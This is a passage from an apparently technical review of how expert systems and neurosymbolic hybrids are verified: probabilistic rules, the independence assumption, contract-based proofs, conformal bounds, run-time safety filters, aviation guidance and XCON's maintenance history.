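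They borrow an example in which a neighbour telephones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" seems to deserve a fairly high certainty factor. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, so the alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary. Anyone who adds earthquakes to the rule base therefore has to revise the burglary rule, and no single number is right both with and without the radio report.

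The difficulty also arises whenever more than two hypotheses compete. Suppose an urn contains either only white balls, only black balls, or equal numbers of both, and all three are equally likely. Drawing a black ball leaves the probability of the mixed urn at one third, so the rule from "black" to "mixed" should have a factor of 0. But if someone has already drawn a white ball and put it back, a black ball proves that the urn is mixed, and the factor should be 1. Few diagnoses involve only two possibilities, and Heckerman and Horvitz find it hard to imagine a practical field that meets all the conditions.

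They recommend influence diagrams, which are close relatives of Bayesian networks. In the diagram for Holmes's alarm, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and a table gives the probability of the alarm for each combination of the two causes. If Holmes remembers that it is the first of April and his neighbour may be playing a prank, he adds an arrow from "April fools" to "phone call" and revises only the table for the phone call. The tables can become large, because an event with n yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities.

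### Why the anomaly checks did not fit

Preece and colleagues surveyed only checkers for rule bases without certainty factors, and their definitions help explain why. They call a rule redundant if removing it changes no conclusion. But if two identical rules each have a certainty factor of 0.6, removing one lowers the certainty of the conclusion from 0.84 to 0.6. The duplicate is therefore not redundant by this definition, although it does more harm than it would in a rule base without certainty factors.

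The definition of conflict, by contrast, can flag errors where there are none. One rule may support a diagnosis with a weight of 0.6 while another counts against it with a weight of −0.3, and both can be correct. A checker that ignored the weights would report a contradiction wherever the evidence was mixed. The definitions also assume that new facts never undo a conclusion, but new evidence often lowers confidence in one.

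Some builders used numbers with a clearer meaning. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, used likelihood ratios directly. This allows a new kind of check, which is whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and the evidence is present half the time, its overall probability must be 0.5. An expert who puts it at 0.2 has given inconsistent probabilities. According to Heckerman, PROSPECTOR's experts often did this, and the system used an updating method that tolerated the inconsistency.

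### Exact rules and probable facts

To find the probability of a conclusion, a probabilistic hybrid such as DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the input cases in which the rules yield it. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, write this as a sum of products. Slightly adapted, it is

P(conclusion) = Σ P(f₁) × P(f₂) × … × P(fₙ),

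where the sum covers the input cases that yield the conclusion, and P(fᵢ) is the probability that fact i has the value it takes in that case.

With both repairs described earlier, the delivery robot goes only if the path is clear and no person is ahead, and it stops if neither fact holds. For a dim image, the network gives `person_ahead` a probability of 0.2 and `path_clear` 0.7.

| `person_ahead` | `path_clear` | Probability | Command |
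|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | stop |
| true | false | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | stop |
| false | true | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | go |
| false | false | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | stop |

The probability of `stop` is 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.44, and that of `go` is 0.56.

This removes the problem with duplicate rules. Each input case counts once, however many rules lead from it to the conclusion, so a second copy of a rule changes nothing. A checker can ignore the probabilities and look for redundancy, conflicts and missing rules as before. If it proves that no input case leads to a forbidden combination, the probability of that combination is zero whatever the network outputs. The benefit disappears if builders attach probabilities to the rules themselves and treat them as independent. Two copies of a rule, each with its own probability of 0.6, would again give 0.84.

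The first row of the table gives a probability of 0.14 to there being both a person ahead and a clear path, although the builders declared that these never occur together. The program multiplied the two probabilities as if the facts were independent. If the facts exclude each other, the same two outputs imply probabilities of 0.2 for a person, 0.7 for a clear path and 0.1 for neither, and the probability of `go` is 0.7 instead of 0.56.

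### The dispute over independence

If the facts are assumed to be independent given the image, a network that reports n facts has to output only n probabilities, rather than one for each of the 2ⁿ input cases. This assumption does little harm when the image makes every fact nearly certain, so that all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It matters when the image leaves some facts in doubt, for instance because something blocks part of the view.

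Suppose the robot stops if either of its two person detectors detects someone, and each gives a probability of 0.6 that someone is there. If the detectors are independent, the probability of stopping is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, the same number MYCIN would have produced. If they always agree, the probability is 0.6. The chance that the robot drives on is therefore 0.16 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

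van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the assumption also distorts training. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. With independent facts, the probability of obeying this rule is 1 − P(red) × P(green). Training can raise it to 1 only by making one of the two probabilities zero, even if nothing in the image indicates which lamp is off. The network cannot express the belief that one lamp is on and that either is equally likely, because two probabilities of 0.5 would put 0.25 on the forbidden combination.

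Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that this bias comes from leaving out negative examples, images that break the rule. They used handwritten digits for the lamps, 1 for on and 0 for off, and told the network only whether each pair obeyed the rule. Networks that assumed independence learned to read both lamps almost perfectly when trained with negative examples, but reported both lamps off for every image when trained without them.

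Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light task has no reasoning shortcuts. The rule is broken only when both lamps are on, so a network can learn what a 1 looks like from the negative examples. They instead tested the exclusive-or task, where a network can swap 0 and 1 and still get every answer right. In 11 of 20 runs, the independent network learned the swap and was almost certain of its wrong readings. Its average confidence in the digits differed from its accuracy by about 55 percentage points.

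A well-calibrated network would give equal probability to the right reading and the swapped one. A network that treats the facts as independent cannot do this, because equal probabilities for each digit spread the probability over all four pairs and make the final answer a coin toss. Networks that could represent dependence, trained to spread probability over every reading that fits the answer, reduced the error to between 7 and 10 points. On the traffic lights, however, the two networks trained this way read the lamps with only 75.7 and 88.8 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent for the independent network. No combination that van Krieken and colleagues tested both avoided overconfidence on the digits and matched the independent network on the traffic lights.

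The two sets of experiments are compatible because they used different tasks. Assuming independence did no harm when the answers determined the facts, but it hid the ambiguity when they did not. A builder usually does not know in advance which case applies, so the second result matters more for safety.

Both sides also agree that builders can express dependence by adding facts to the rules, a point that *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also makes. For the robot's two detectors, builders could add the fact `glare`, with a probability of 0.25, and a rule that neither detector works in glare. If each detector fires with a probability of 0.8 when there is no glare, its overall probability of firing is 0.6. The probability that at least one fires is then 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72, instead of the 0.84 expected if the detectors were independent. This method works only if someone has thought of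 glare. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call it a misconception that hybrids require independence and list several systems that do without it. Independence remains the default assumption in many implementations, as Marconato and colleagues note.

### What the sum costs

Thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion input cases. Adding up their probabilities is at least as hard as checking for anomalies, because the program has to account for every case that yields a conclusion, while a solver looking for a conflict can stop at the first one.

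The usual remedy is to compile the rules once into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications, which then computes the answer quickly for each new image. But some rule sets are too hard to compile. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no exact compiler can handle the rules of an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku, although they consist of only 810 statements that two cells must differ.

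A common shortcut is to compute the probability of satisfying each rule separately and multiply the results. This is correct only if the rules have no facts in common, and otherwise the error can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example of a driving network with outputs "stop" and "go", the probability of obeying the rule against having both was 0.73. If someone had entered that rule twice, the probability would still be 0.73, but the shortcut would double-count the rule and give 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53.

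For safety, an approximation with guaranteed bounds is more useful. *DPNL* (2026) describes a search that can stop early and report lower and upper bounds on a probability. After the first three rows of the robot's table, such a search has found a probability of 0.20 for `stop` and 0.56 for `go`. The remaining 0.24 could belong to either, so the probability of `stop` lies between 0.20 and 0.44.

### Carrying bounds from the image to the conclusion

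All these calculations start from one image and the probabilities the network gives for it. A verifier also needs to know whether a slightly different image would change the conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

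Their main example has two networks that look at the same dashboard-camera image. One reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. The rules are that the car must brake for either obstacle and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. The method has four steps:

1. A compiler turns the rules into a logical circuit of "and", "or" and "not".
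2. The program replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition, and "not" with subtraction from 1. The result is an arithmetic circuit that computes the probability that the networks' outputs obey the rules.
3. It joins the networks and the circuit into a single computation, stored in a format that existing tools for verifying neural networks can read.
4. One of these tools replaces each pixel by a range of width ε on either side and carries the ranges through every layer and then through the circuit. If the lower end of the final range is above 0.5, the image passes.

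The car obeys the rules if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car in front. If the probabilities are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, the circuit gives a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724 that the car obeys the rules. This calculation treats braking and accelerating as two outcomes of one choice. If it treated them as independent, the same probabilities would give 0.497, just below the pass mark.

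The ranges are safe but wider than they need to be. In the robot example, suppose small changes to the image can move `person_ahead` between 0.1 and 0.3 and `path_clear` between 0.6 and 0.8. A circuit might compute `stop` as P(person) + (1 − P(person)) × (1 − P(clear)). To get the upper end, the tool computes 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66. But this uses 0.3 for P(person) in the first term and 0.1 in the second, and P(person) cannot have both values for the same image. The true range is 0.28 to 0.58, while the tool reports 0.24 to 0.66.

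To get the exact range, a program may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of lower and upper ends for n outputs. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact problem, starting from uncompiled rules, is NP^#P-hard, meaning it combines a hard search with a hard count at every step. Their method avoids this by accepting wider ranges, so it may fail to pass an image that should pass, though it never passes one that should fail.

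They measured the looseness on a task in which a network reads several handwritten digits and the rules add them up. They compared their method with one that used the same ranges for the network but an exact solver for the circuit. With two digits and ε = 0.001, both methods proved 90.6 percent of the cases robust. With five digits, theirs proved 76.7 percent and the exact solver 78.3 percent. So passing ranges through the rules only slightly reduced the share of cases proved robust here. With five digits and ε = 0.01, the exact solver did not finish a single case within 72 hours. The experiment does not measure how much the ranges widen inside the network, since both methods handled that part the same way. An exact tool needed an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

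For the driving rules, they took 3,143 frames from dashboard videos and trained two six-layer networks, which were 97.2 and 96.3 percent accurate. Each check took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to any pixel (ε) | Test images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, and the method could prove nothing even for changes a quarter of that size. The networks may well be more stable than this result suggests, because a failed proof does not mean that any nearby image breaks the rules. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter ranges and training methods that make networks easier to verify.

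Even a successful proof shows only that the networks' outputs agree with each other. Suppose one network fails to detect a red light, giving 0.01 for each obstacle, and the other gives a probability of 0.99 for accelerating. The circuit then outputs 0.98, and the image can pass the check by a wide margin even though the car drives through the light.

### Calibration and dependence

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the facts are true. Suppose it gives `person_ahead` a probability of 0.01 in each of 10,000 images, and the robot drives on. If the network is calibrated, about 100 of the images contain a person. If 300 do, the real risk is three times the computed risk, and the rules pass the error on unchanged. The builders can detect this error only with labelled images. To be 95 percent confident that a person is present in fewer than one in a million of the images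 where the robot drives on, they would need about three million such images, sampled independently, with no person in any of them. This would limit the risk only for a single decision, and a robot makes many.

The experts who supplied numbers for the early systems were not well calibrated either. Heckerman notes that people tend to overestimate probabilities near 0 and underestimate those near 1. The independent networks in the exclusive-or experiment made the opposite error, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when they should have given intermediate ones.

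The builders can deal with unknown dependence between detectors by assuming the worst case. If each of the robot's two detectors has a probability of 0.6 of reporting a person, the probability that both miss is at most 0.4, however they depend on each other. Ten such detectors would all miss with a probability of about 0.0001 if they were independent, but without that assumption the limit is still 0.4. To claim a lower probability, the builders have to measure how often the detectors miss the same person.

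## Can a safety property be proved for the whole hybrid system?

Researchers have proved safety properties for complete hybrid systems, but the published examples are small, and their networks take only a few numerical inputs with known meanings. The researchers split the property into contracts, which specify what each component must do under stated assumptions, and prove each contract with a suitable tool. If the network takes camera images as input, no formula defines the right answer for every image, so part of the safety argument has to rest on measured error rates or on a filter that blocks unsafe actions. All these results depend on a model of the world, which may be wrong.

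### Two methods that nobody measured

Preece describes two ways to verify an expert system beyond searching for anomalies. In a formal proof, the builders write a requirement in logic and prove that the system meets it. In cross-reference verification, they compare descriptions of the system at different levels. For example, every concept in the experts' model of the subject should have a counterpart in both the design and the finished program.

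Preece examined five studies of how well methods for checking expert systems worked, and knew of no data on proof or cross-checking. The studies did measure other methods. In one, three tools together found at least 61 percent of the errors that researchers had put into each of three versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults.

Both methods need something to compare the program with. A proof needs a formal specification, and Preece thought builders could rarely ensure that it stated the users' requirements completely and correctly. Cross-checking needs separate descriptions at several levels, but the five studies applied their methods directly only to the finished program. Preece expected formal proof to be worthwhile mainly where a wrong decision would be dangerous or very costly. Hybrids that control vehicles and medical devices qualify, but the older record contains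 no evidence on how well proof would work for them.

### Splitting the property into contracts

Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes ten images a second, and can brake from full speed to a standstill in one second. Its builders want to prove that it stops before it reaches someone standing in its path. They could divide the property into three contracts:

- Network: when a person stands within 2 metres, at least one of any five consecutive images produces `person_ahead`.
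- Rules: after a single report of `person_ahead`, the command stays at `stop` until an attendant releases the robot.
- Brakes: after the command `stop`, the robot comes to rest within half a metre.

Five images take half a second, during which the robot travels at most half a metre. Braking takes another half metre, so the robot stops with a metre to spare.

Writing the contracts down shows that the earlier rules have no memory, so `stop` would lapse as soon as the network missed the person in the next image. The four anomaly checks would not find this fault because they each cover only one set of facts at a time.

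Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the general form of such an argument. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world, Φ the safety property of the whole system, and ψ the network's contract. Two proofs are then enough:

- ψ(N), which means that this network meets its contract.
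- ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))) for every f, which means that any controller that meets the contract keeps the whole system safe.

The proof about the whole system never looks inside the network. If the builders retrain the network, they only have to prove ψ(N) again.

Other tools analyse the network and the physics together by calculating every state the system could reach. They need less human work, but Daggitt and colleagues report that they rarely cover more than a few hundred steps, which is less than a minute for a controller that acts ten times a second. A proof by induction covers any length of time because it shows that a safe state always leads to another safe state.

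### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. They took the problem from an older proof in which people had written the controller by hand, and replaced that controller with a neural network. In each time step:

1. The wind speed changes by at most 1.
2. The car's position across the road changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
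3. A sensor measures the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The network receives the new reading and the previous one, and the software adds the network's output to the sideways velocity.

The property to prove is that the car never leaves the road. If x is the new reading and y the previous one, the network's contract is

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, whenever x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

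The expression 2x − y is the car's predicted next position. The car has just drifted by x − y, so if it drifts by the same amount again, it will arrive at x + (x − y). The contract therefore requires the network's output to cancel the predicted position to within 1.25. If the previous reading was 1 and the new one is 1.5, the prediction is 2, and the output must lie between −3.25 and −0.75.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, add up everything that can push its next position away from the centre:

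- The network leaves less than 1.25 of the predicted position uncorrected.
- The wind can change by 1.
- The prediction uses readings instead of true positions, which can put it wrong by 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The total is less than 3, so the car stays on a road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre. Its next reading is then within 3.25, so the contract also applies in the next step. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, the same argument applies at every step.

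Marabou, a neural-network verifier, proves the network's part. It searches the whole range of readings for a pair that breaks the contract, and if it reports none, the contract holds for every pair in the range. Daggitt and colleagues proved the rest in four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), which are programs that check every step of a proof that a person has helped to write.

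### Joining the two proofs

The neural and symbolic halves need different tools because a realistic network is hard to represent in a theorem prover. A common network format has about 3,500 kinds of operation. Earlier attempts to represent a trained network in a prover supported only three, and had trouble with larger networks.

In earlier work called VerSAILLE, researchers used a theorem prover to show that a range of control actions was safe, and derived from this the conditions a network had to satisfy. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug-delivery system, describes their use of the method for aircraft collision avoidance. But according to Daggitt and colleagues, people worked out on paper how the safety proof and the proof about the network fit together. Someone could copy a bound wrongly or mix up two units, and no program would detect the error.

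Vehicle, a language for writing such contracts, removes this step. The builder writes the contract once. Vehicle turns it into a training objective for the network, a query for Marabou and a statement in the theorem prover, where the network appears as an unspecified function that satisfies the contract. This is an automated form of the cross-checking that Preece described, since the three descriptions of the system stay consistent because they come from a single text.

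A subtler mismatch can arise between what a symbol means and the numbers the network receives. *Vehicle* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, calls this the embedding gap. For example, engineers often rescale a network's inputs before training. They might map positions from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, so that a position of 3.25 reaches the network as about 0.91. If someone forgot the conversion when writing the query, Marabou would test the network on numbers as high as 3.25, although its inputs in use never exceed 1. The proof might succeed, but it would cover the wrong inputs. Engineers can avoid this by writing the contract in ordinary units and including the conversion in it.

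This works for the car because a simple formula links the position to the network's input. No such formula links the word "person" to the pixels of an image, so the method does not remove the grounding errors described earlier.

The joined proof also relies on software that the theorem prover does not check. The prover accepts the network's contract as an assumption, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could make the result false. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can detect whether someone has replaced the verified network file by comparing a stored fingerprint of it with the current file. The versions for Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet have this check. Researchers are developing verifiers that produce proofs a theorem prover can check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to add these to Vehicle.

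A contract can also be impossible to satisfy. The statement "any controller that meets the contract is safe" would then be true but useless, because no controller meets the contract. The only way to rule this out is to produce a network that meets it.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues did this in their other example, a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network determines each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a set limit. This is harder to prove than the car's property because the concentration changes continuously between doses.

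After each dose, the drug's concentration rises to a peak and then declines. The device waits at least until the peak has passed before giving the next dose, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall from then on. The network's contract requires the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay within the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 15, the new dose may add at most 25 at its peak. The proof that this contract keeps the concentration within the limit takes about 1,200 lines in Rocq. Marabou verified that the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, meets the contract.

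The proof covers only overdoses. A network that never gave any vancomycin would also meet the contract, although the patient might die of the infection. The proof also holds only for the ranges in the contract, such as ages from 18 to 89 and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees. If a patient has a temperature of 41 degrees, the network may still output a dose, but nobody has proved that the dose is safe.

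### Contracts for networks that perceive

The proof for the car assumes that its sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If a network estimated the position from camera images, its builders would have to justify that number.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a perception contract for this purpose. For every true state of the system, the contract gives a set of outputs that the network may produce. The network's actual output must always lie in this set, at least under stated conditions such as daylight, and the system must stay safe whichever output from the set the network produces. For the car, the set contains every reading within 0.25 of the true position, and the induction above proves that the car stays safe with any of them. Showing that the network's output always lies in the set is much harder, because nobody can list all the images that a camera might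 take.

Conformal prediction offers a statistical substitute. Engineers collect images for which they know the true position, run the network on them, and sort its errors by size. With 999 images, they take the 990th smallest error as their bound. The error on a new image then has at least a 99 percent probability of staying within the bound. In general, with n images and a permitted failure probability of α, they take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

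The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the new image has to come from the same source as the old ones, so a bound that engineers calculate from images taken on sunny days does not cover images taken in fog. High confidence also requires a lot of data, since n + 1 must be at least 1/α. For a failure probability of one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 labelled images.

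A single bound for all situations can be very pessimistic. If a network might misjudge the car's position by 0.1 near the centre of the road and by 0.4 near the edge, the bound has to allow for an error of 0.4 everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates separate bounds for different states. It tested them on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Compared with bounds that varied only with time, the state-dependent bounds gave a much smaller set of states that the car might reach, which made it easier to show that the car avoided the dangerous ones. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) added an automatic search for the best way to divide up the states,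 and obtained tighter results than earlier methods in two case studies.

### How small error rates add up

These bounds apply to one image at a time, but a robot processes thousands. Suppose the robot's network processes ten images a second and misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 images. If someone is in view for an hour, the network processes 36,000 images of them. The simplest upper limit on the probability of at least one miss is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of a miss in each image and holds whether or not the misses are independent. Here it gives 36,000 × 0.001 = 36, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

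The robot's contract fails only after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.001⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. The union bound over 36,000 possible starting points would then be 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, far below one in a million.

But the misses are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and light, so a network that misses the person once will probably miss them again. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of this second miss.

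| Probability of missing the person again after a miss | Probability of five misses in a row from a given image | Union bound for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0036 |
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.00066 | 23.6 |

In the last row, the 36 misses expected in an hour would come in three or four groups, about two of which would last at least five images. The network's error rate per image is the same in every row.

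The builders could avoid the problem by treating each whole encounter with a person as one sample. If the robot handled 3,000 independent encounters without five misses in a row, they could be 95 percent confident that the contract fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 encounters. This bound is much weaker than 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, but it does not rely on a false assumption. They could also apply conformal prediction this way, using only the largest error from each run.

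A complete argument will then combine contracts that rest on proofs with contracts that rest on tests, and *ScenicProver* (2025) describes a framework for doing this. Suppose the robot's builders have proved the contract for the rules, while the network's contract fails in at most 10 of 10,000 encounters and the brakes' contract in at most 1. The whole system then fails in at most 11 of 10,000 encounters, and further work on the rules cannot lower that bound.

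### Blocking unsafe actions

Builders can also enforce a contract while the system runs. In the car, a filter could calculate 2x − y and check the network's output before it reaches the steering. If the previous reading was 1, the new reading is 1.5, and the network outputs 0.5, the filter would replace the output with a value just below −0.75, the nearest that the contract allows. The proof of the whole system then applies to any network, even an untrained one, and builders only have to verify the filter, which is a few lines of ordinary code.

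The filter could steer the car without the network by always outputting −(2x − y). A network is worth having only if it improves something else, such as the smoothness of the ride. *Vehicle* suggests designing hybrids this way, so that builders can formally verify the safety-critical properties and use the network for the other goals.

Some unsafe actions have no safe action close to them. In a design called Simplex, a monitor watches the learned controller and hands over to a simpler, verified controller when danger is near. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes Simplex the last layer of its proposed design for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models. The monitor has to hand over early enough. The delivery robot needs half a metre to brake, so a monitor that reacts when a person is 0.4 metres away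 is too late. There must also be a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping, which a corridor robot can do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

The monitor, like a shield, may depend on a network for its facts. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want perception components to report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high or the conditions differ from those they were built for. The robot's rules could then map `unknown` to `stop`. This closes a gap in the earlier rules, which treated a missing report the same as the absence of a person. It could also make the robot very slow. If the network reports `unknown` in 1 percent of images, the robot may have to stop as often as every ten seconds.

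A filter has the same weakness as the proof it enforces. If the sensor reads 0 when the car is at the edge of the road, the filter will allow an output that takes the car off the road.

### What if the property or the model is wrong?

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and sensor signals are precise but have no clear meaning. The properties builders prove are therefore narrower than the ones they want.

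The robot can hit someone even when every contract holds and the proof is valid, because its builders assumed that people stand still. The contracts guarantee that it stops within a metre, which protects someone standing 2 metres away. Suppose that person is instead walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second while looking at a phone. In the half second before the robot brakes, the gap shrinks from 2 metres to 0.8. The two collide about 0.4 seconds later, when the robot is still moving at 0.64 metres per second.

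The published examples make similar simplifications. Daggitt and colleagues model the car as moving in discrete steps, although they consider a continuous model better. *Vehicle* describes the car example as a toy scenario without obstacles or a destination. Their vancomycin model treats the body as a single volume of blood.

One reply to the objection is that people must at least state their assumptions to write a proof, and they can then question them. The car's proof also shows which assumptions matter most. Sensor error counts three times in the sum, so raising it from 0.25 to 0.3 raises the total from 3 to 3.15, and the proof fails. The same increase in the change of wind would add only 0.05. The builders therefore know to measure the sensor's error especially carefully.

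Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues favour another reply, which is to monitor the assumptions during operation and switch to a safer mode when one fails. In the car, the software can predict the next reading as 2x − y plus the network's output. If the assumptions about the wind and the sensor hold, this prediction will be off by at most 2, because the wind contributes up to 1 and the errors in the three readings contribute up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25. A larger difference proves that an assumption is false.

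However, this monitor would miss a sensor that always reads 1 unit too high, because the same error in all three readings cancels out. The car would steer 1 unit too far to one side and could end up nearly 3.25 units from the centre, off the road. To detect this fault, the car needs another source of position data, such as a map or a second kind of sensor.

Builders can also test whether the model matches reality. This is difficult in simulation, since the simulator may contain the same errors as the model. *ScenicProver* lists the gap between simulation and reality as a problem for future work.

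These replies make a wrong model easier to find, but none of them can show that the list of assumptions is complete. The robot's monitor would check how fast people move only if someone had realised that their speed mattered. Preece's doubt about formal specifications therefore also applies to hybrids. A proof still rules out the failures that could happen even if every assumption were true, so testers can concentrate on the assumptions.

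### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators demand very strong evidence of safety, but they have only begun to address hybrids. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposed rules cover systems that learn from data, and the agency plans to add knowledge-based and hybrid systems later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

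In June 2026, the agency released a draft of its wider guidance, the concept paper Proposed Issue 03. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. The consultation ran until 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, explains that the draft counts a system as symbolic AI if its engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base, but not if it is an ordinary program whose hand-written rules engineers can trace one by one. The definition would therefore include an expert system like MYCIN. The draft also covers hybrids. For knowledge-based systems, it requires evidence that the knowledge is correct, complete and representative. The old searches for conflicts and missing rules could supply part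 of this evidence, although, as shown earlier, a rule base can pass them all and still be false.

The draft requires applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works within them, rather than prove everything it might do. By the same account, the agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a system that learns or reasons, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead. The ranges in a contract, such as the ages and temperatures in the vancomycin example, are a precise way to define the operating conditions. The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

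In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants. These include whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme cases, how it supports the safety assessment, and how the operator will notice if performance declines or the incoming data change. A proof based on contracts helps answer the question about the safety assessment, because it shows how each piece of evidence supports the overall property. It does not answer the question about changing data, because detecting those changes requires monitoring after the system enters service.

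The same paper discusses AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may need no approval of its own if something independent fully verifies its output. A language model that writes rules would therefore arguably need no approval if a solver proves that the rules satisfy a separately approved specification.

Applicants can largely choose how to produce the evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. An applicant could therefore offer a proof in Rocq, a conformal bound or a run-time filter, but would have to convince the agency that the method was adequate. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working towards requirements for specific aviation activities.

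## Why did rule bases decay in use, and do hybrids decay the same way?

Rule bases decayed because the facts they described kept changing, and because their developers left much of what made the rules work together unstated. A rule base could give good answers for years even as each change to it took more effort. Hybrids have the same problems, and their network or language model can also change while the rules stay the same. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a hybrid through years of maintenance. The closest evidence comes from hospital alert rules, which often fail after a change in another system.

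### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation received XCON from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, with about 750 rules. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists and that none of them knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and by 1984 it had 2,500.

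Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change.

Size explains part of this. Between 1980 and 1987 the number of rules grew about eightfold, but the number of pairs of rules grew from about 281,000 to 19 million. The two rules in most pairs are unrelated, but a maintainer has to know which pairs are exceptions. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital set up a fourteen-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

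The products caused much of the change. AT&T built a similar program, PROSE, to configure telephone equipment, and *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues) reports that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The developers could not choose when the products changed, and if PROSE could not handle a new product on the day it went on sale, nobody could use it to order that product. Legal expert systems also had to keep up with changes outside their developers' control. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, note that legislators amend and repeal laws at irregular intervals, and they think this limited the systems' practical use.

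### Control hidden in the rules

XCON became harder to change over time, which changes in the products do not explain. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call its maintenance a nightmare and blame rules whose purpose nobody had stated. Many rules both recorded a fact about computers and helped determine what the program did next.

The delivery robot can show how this goes wrong. XCON's engine preferred the rule that matched more of the data. Suppose the robot's engine does the same, and it has these two rules:

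- `path_clear` → `go`
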